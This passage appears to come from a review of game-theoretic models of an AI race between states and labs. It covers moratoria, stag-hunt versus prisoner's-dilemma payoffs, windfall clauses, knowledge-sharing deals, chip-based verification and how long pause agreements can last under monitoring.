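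Roussel and colleagues call s = 1 a moratorium, but in their model two pausing states still develop superintelligence. One of them safely wins the prize, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. In an ordinary moratorium, nobody builds the technology and neither state wins a prize.

Suppose that each state values such a halt at 0.5 as well, halfway between winning and losing, and that a state which breaks it is sure to win. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, and the halt holds if C is above 2.3 instead of 1.6. The larger change is that the other border disappears. A state that stops completely can't beat a racer, so the risk of disaster is the same whether it stops or races, and the disaster cancels out of the comparison as in the preemption model. Their finding that self-interest can lead a state to pause alone therefore applies to careful development, not to a government that shuts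 its programme down.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A RAND report has a title that suggests the first answer. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

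(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt, when c is larger. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating against a rival that doesn't. With A = 100, B = 0 and x = 0.1, the border is at c = 40. If second place is worth 60, it falls to 16.

Here too, c cancels out against an accelerating rival, however large it is, because the model assumes that both countries suffer c once either has accelerated, even if the careful one finishes first. If they suffered it only when the accelerating country won, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful country's win would prevent the damage. With the same numbers, the border of the prisoner's dilemma would move only from 40 to 44, but above c = 400 the baseline would become the best reply to an accelerating rival.

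Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn money from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. With c = 30, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the gain from accelerating exceeds the cost by 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country has no reason to accelerate as long as the baseline pace earns it at least 1.1 more per round. At a 50 percent chance, that minimum rises to 10, so restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

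*The Manhattan Trap* argues for a trust dilemma on different grounds. It accepts the main premise of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that this makes racing dangerous. A rival facing permanent subordination might attack data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat any army would be ruinous if its makers lost control of it. The few people who commanded it could also overthrow their own government. In the paper's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do so.

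The illustration assumes its conclusion, though, because its payoffs already make restraint the best reply to restraint. Katzke and Futerman write that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political collapse is enough to produce these preferences. The chance required depends on how bad the disaster is compared with the prize.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post of August 2026, works this out. Neither side gains or loses if nobody builds, and a lone builder wins unless it loses control. Building alone is a mistake when the probability of disaster exceeds

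value of winning / (value of winning + cost of disaster)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt is at a 10 percent chance of doom. If it is 99 times as bad, the border is at 1 percent. The post responds to a claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. That claim holds only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good.

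How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect this border, because nobody loses while an agreement holds. The post makes this point against people who cite the horror of losing as proof of a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing is, the more the states must trust each other for an agreement to work. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent and a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back once it is 44 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is as bad as the disaster, it has to be 80 percent sure.

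This is a difficulty for *The Manhattan Trap*, which treats a rival's dominance and the loss of control as equally bad in one of its examples. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, so it builds. Because the two outcomes are equally bad, the choice depends only on which is more likely, however terrible both are. The paper argues that checks on compliance could be "far from perfect" because the gap between restraint and racing is so wide. A decisive military advantage widens that gap, but it also makes being deceived more harmful.

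### Is the other state racing?

In most of these games, a state that is sure its rival will race should race too, so what real governments should do depends heavily on what they expect of each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They contrast this with American talk of a race already under way, including President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

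If they are right, the preemption model's main premise does not hold. In the earlier example, with a 10 percent chance that the rival would never deploy, a state would wait if the loss from a disaster exceeded 300. At 50 percent, it would wait if the loss exceeded 60, three times the value of the prize.

However, China's restraint might not last if the United States raced, and other rivalries could grow alongside this one. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a game in which the two countries can sabotage each other. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but when the game is played only once, each country sabotages the other. Root finds that repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike, while cumulative risks to both countries could create conditions for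 cooperation. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition could help, but the countries in their model could not attack each other's programmes.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, which would raise C, the harm from a disaster relative to the value of winning, and move the game toward a moratorium. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, polls in which about 60 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern spread, but it doesn't measure C. Over the same years, governments may also have come to expect a larger prize, which would lower C.

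## Bargains that share the prize or the technology

Under a moratorium, each side gets only the other's restraint, but rivals can also offer part of the prize or share technology in exchange for restraint. Such a deal can benefit both sides whenever racing destroys value they could have divided. Suppose two rivals race for a prize worth 100, the leader wins 70 percent of the time, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. The expected value of racing is 56 for the leader and 24 for the laggard. A safe agreement leaves the whole 100 to divide, so both do better under any split that gives the leader between 56 and 76.

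In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that rational states almost always have some settlement that both would prefer to a costly and risky fight. They can still fail to reach it because they hide their strength to get better terms, or because one of them can't make a believable promise to keep the deal, which political scientists call the commitment problem. This problem is severe in a race for a decisive technology, because a leader that has won holds the whole prize and a laggard that stopped racing can no longer punish it for breaking the deal.

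### A promise to give away the winnings

In a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the 2016 model in their 2021 report by having the winner give away a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, d, measures how much less a firm values donated money than money it keeps, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as enmity between firms. With d = 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 percent as much to the firm as a dollar it keeps.

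Winner and loser value the donated part equally, so they compete only for the part that the winner keeps. Working through the payoffs gives

effective enmity = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

and the firms choose their safety levels as if this were their real enmity. The table shows the case that Bova and colleagues use as typical, with two firms, µ = 2, e = 0.5 and public capabilities. The figures follow from their formulas.

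| Share given away | Disaster risk, d = 0.2 | Each firm's expected payoff, d = 0.2 | Disaster risk, d = 0.5 | Each firm's expected payoff, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 13% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.53 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.50 |

If firms value the causes that receive the money highly enough, they do best by pledging everything, because the safety they gain is worth more than the profit they give up. A full pledge leaves each firm with 1 − d, so firms in this example sign when d is below about 0.42.

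Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, racing is worth only 0.33 to each, and they accept a full pledge for d up to 0.67. At d = 0.67, they would sign even though they would rather have a rival win than have the money donated.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm handicaps itself alone. They also find that a full pledge guarantees complete safety, except when each firm knows only its own capability. In that case, the pledge lowers the risk in the same example only from 19 to 8 percent, because weak firms still fear losing to a more reckless rival.

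### Whether the winner pays

Firms sign the clause early, when nobody knows who will lead, and may regret it later. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to leave, because learning each other's capabilities usually strengthens the case for a clause. Their typical case doesn't support this. With a full pledge and d = 0.2, the leader gets 0.8 under the clause, but a leader more than 0.4 ahead in capability would get more without the clause. Two firms drawn at random differ by that much 64 percent of the time.

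These departures would reduce safety only a little, since a leader that far ahead is already careful. Even if leaders left whenever it suited them, the disaster risk would stay below 1 percent, but the laggards and the good causes would lose the money.

A bigger problem is a winner that stays in the clause until it wins and then refuses to pay. If firms expect that, the promise doesn't affect their enmity and the risk returns to 23 percent. Bova and colleagues concede that a firm with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

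A clause agreed late can work with a smaller pledge. Suppose capabilities are public and the leader is 0.25 ahead, and would therefore choose a safety level of 0.5. At d = 0.2, a pledge of 56 percent is enough to make it choose full safety, and its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89. The leader gains most from the clause when the race is close, which is also when the race is most dangerous.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that splitting the prize equally also removes the "suicide region" in the preemption game between states. A smaller share for the loser can be enough. In the earlier example, with a deployment cost of 10, an 80 percent chance of safety and a disaster loss of 100, the region disappears once the loser receives 40 percent of the prize. With a disaster loss of 1,000, the loser must receive about 49 percent. A worse disaster requires a more equal split,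 although the size of the disaster had no effect on the decision to deploy first.

Labs still have some reason to hurry when they share a prize. In Gan's model of three labs, each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, so even when a lottery decides who wins the prize, the chance of catastrophe is about twice as high as under a common rule. In the 2016 model, a full pledge can do better because it gives all the firms the same stake in a safe outcome.

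### Technology in exchange for restraint

A leader can also bargain by sharing knowledge during the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that accumulate discoveries in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. In each period a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. In their main example, research produces a discovery 40 percent of the time and causes accidents that lower each state's payoff by 0.25 on average. Each discovery that extends the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. In each period from then on, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4.

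Ordinary discoveries also bring in income. The states split the income from discoveries they both know about, and the leader keeps all the income from those it alone knows about.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The laggard saves the cost of research and still receives a growing income, while the leader is sure to make the breakthrough first. With only one state doing research, there are half as many accidents per period. The breakthrough takes 25 periods on average, only slightly longer than in a race, because a racing laggard would mostly repeat discoveries the leader had already made.

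Whether both sides accept depends on how far behind the laggard is. In the example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway. Both accept only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

The effect appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research, but not so valuable that a deal is impossible at any gap. If they are worth little, a laggard far enough behind drops out or takes the deal, so a wide gap is safe.

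Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's penalty from 4 to 1, the deal fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to make the concessions needed to avoid one. They derived the conditions for the Goldilocks effect partly by computation, so they are less general than fully proved conditions would be.

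### Why money can fail where knowledge works

Paying the laggard to stay out often fails, though it looks simpler. The leader keeps making discoveries without sharing them, so eventually the laggard is too far behind to race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and would start racing just before that point. The leader foresees that too and would stop paying even earlier, and so on back to the start. A single payment in advance is no better, because the laggard can take the money and race.

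When the leader shares knowledge with the laggard, the laggard stays close enough to threaten to race, and that threat makes the leader keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge works and paying money does not when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. In some other cases, only money works.

The threat lasts only until the breakthrough. The leader doesn't share its final discovery, and in the example the laggard then loses 4 per period forever. The laggard accepts the deal because that loss is distant and it discounts the future by 5 percent a period.

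*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes that labs pay an intermediary to arrange exchanges of compute, data and research, with the fees funding safety research. Labs join only if the fee is below both their gain from the exchange and the cost of arranging it themselves. But exchanges also speed up the race, so Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected damage they add. If a disaster would be damaging enough, that fee exceeds what the labs gain, so they make no deals and fund no safety research through the intermediary.

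### The non-proliferation treaty

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear states might grow enormously within a decade. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, but only nine have them. The American and Soviet draft of 1966 only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within ten years, objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. The final text of 1968 promised these countries access to civilian nuclear technology.

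Stafford and Trager interpret the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of the Goldilocks effect. Some states were close enough to a bomb to be worth offering a deal, and most were far enough away to accept civilian technology instead of building one.

The evidence on whether the trade reduced proliferation is mixed. Some studies find that countries which receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them finds that signing the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The superpowers also had nuclear weapons already and offered many states protection, whereas in the model neither side has made the breakthrough yet and the leader offers only knowledge.

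### How much a cheat can gain

An agreement has to survive the temptation to break it in secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements enforced through AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has computed, or refuse to run forbidden work. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two states, winning a race is worth U, and losing it is worth nothing, the same as a disaster. P is the chance that a race ends in disaster, and w is the chance that the first state to defect wins the race if there is no disaster. Neither state gains by defecting if

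U × (1 − P) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest U = 1.5 and P = 10 percent. With these values, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If a rival notices at once and both race from the same point, that chance is about 50 percent. To gain from defecting, the defector therefore has to build a substantial lead before a rival notices.

The limit depends on how much winning and losing are worth. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls from 74 to 56 percent. If winning is worth 1.5 and losing is worth 0.5 instead of nothing, it falls to 61 percent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer losing to a rival over a disaster, which makes cheating more tempting than in their main calculation.

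If the chance of disaster is high enough, the agreement is stable no matter how large an advantage a cheater has. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/U, or 67 percent, but their own condition implies 1 − 1/U, or 33 percent.

A state that is already ahead may refuse to join. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to it under the same assumptions, slightly more than the agreement. The laggard would then have to offer it concessions, whereas in Stafford and Trager's deal the leader makes them.

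Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare chips that only report with chips that enforce rules. If one state breaks a reporting agreement, its rival can drop its own restraint the same day, so the first state gains little by cheating. If one state secretly finds a way around enforced rules, its rival's chips still obey them, and the cheating state's lead grows until the rival also finds a way around them. Stronger controls can therefore make an agreement less stable.

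### Agreements with a clock

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a cheat's advantage stays the same however long the agreement lasts. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), it grows. A leader and a follower six months behind both stop capability research and continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, because most of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But the stock of chips doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After both sides have complied for two years, the capability gap is the same, but catching up would take less than six months.

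Gan assigns a payoff of 2.5 to each country if both pause, 3.2 to a country that breaks out undetected, 1.0 to each if both race, and 0.6 to a country that waits while its rival advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors make findings at random times, and a country caught within the catch-up time gets the race payoff. Cheating has no advantage once the chance of being caught in that time reaches 32 percent, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for pausing. A shorter catch-up time requires more frequent findings, which each country pays for.

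| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the payoff from pausing falls below the 1.0 that racing gives, and a country would rather race than pay the inspectors. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36-month pause. If it costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If they also commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause between the United States and China, would need to last five years.

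Rivals that are more alike have less time to reach an agreement. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. This casts doubt on the hope that equal powers make the best treaty partners.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose rather than measured, and Gan warns against reading them as how long real treaties would last. They also depend on the assumption that the moment the follower catches up is decisive. In one simulation, the follower overtakes a leader that waits out the pause, but the leader restarts and reaches the final milestone first. If only the final milestone mattered, the follower would have no reason to break out.

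### Whether the victim would respond

Aarne and Petrie assume that a state always returns to the race when it detects cheating, so in their model a more dangerous race makes an agreement more stable. In Gan's model, the state returns to the race only if it prefers racing to waiting. If the race is dangerous enough, it prefers to wait, and the risk of being caught no longer deters cheating. With Gan's payoffs, this happens when the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race exceeds about 53 percent and the other risks stay the same.

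When Gan uses the takeoff model's risks, a race at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible at month 6.1, but the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. If the takeoff model's risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

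### What inspectors have to find

In these models, inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. At the start of Gan's pause, an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68 percent of the time, but the expected loss is just large enough to deter it. Deterrence could fail if the other side miscalculates or cares more about winning than Gan assumes. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what the countries are willing to pay for.

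The difficulty of detecting AI research matters more than any other feature of verification here. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centres and chips are the only inputs with a large physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. The follower in Gan's model, for example, does only as much research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce, and copies the rest. Inspectors who only count chips could easily miss a programme of that size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore adds methods aimed at people, such as interviews with lie detection and sting operations against those willing to join a secret project. If each finding cost about three-quarters more than Gan assumes, the agreement would fail on its first day.

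Stafford and Trager's deal requires less inspection. In some cases it holds even if the laggard can do research in secret, because doing so would risk its supply of technology for a small chance of winning. They also let the leader hide its discoveries. The laggard then expects one piece of technology at fixed intervals, however the leader's research is going. The deal collapses if a long run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, because the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

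### Promises that outlast the balance of power

Inspections during a race cannot show what the winner will do afterwards. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. Rivals who are not convinced may attack before the United States gains that advantage.

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. First, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A promise backed by reputation works only if an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and a government that dominates the world has little need for a good reputation. Second, governments change. Even a sincere promise binds only the people who made it, and gaining power may change those people too.

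Both obstacles apply to the windfall clause, which requires the winner to pay when it is strongest. Stafford and Trager's deal avoids them for a time by making small transfers while the laggard can still race. For the period after the breakthrough, Patell and Guest consider ways to make abuse difficult instead of penalizing it, such as building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the AI systems themselves. They regard the more ambitious technical versions as speculative.

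They are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure what will happen. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would abuse it. If the rival puts each of these at 50 percent, it sees a 12.5 percent chance of being crushed. Measures that lower only the last figure to 25 percent halve that chance. This may be enough to make a preventive war look worse than waiting, even though the promise is far from certain. If the rival also expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to hold until then.
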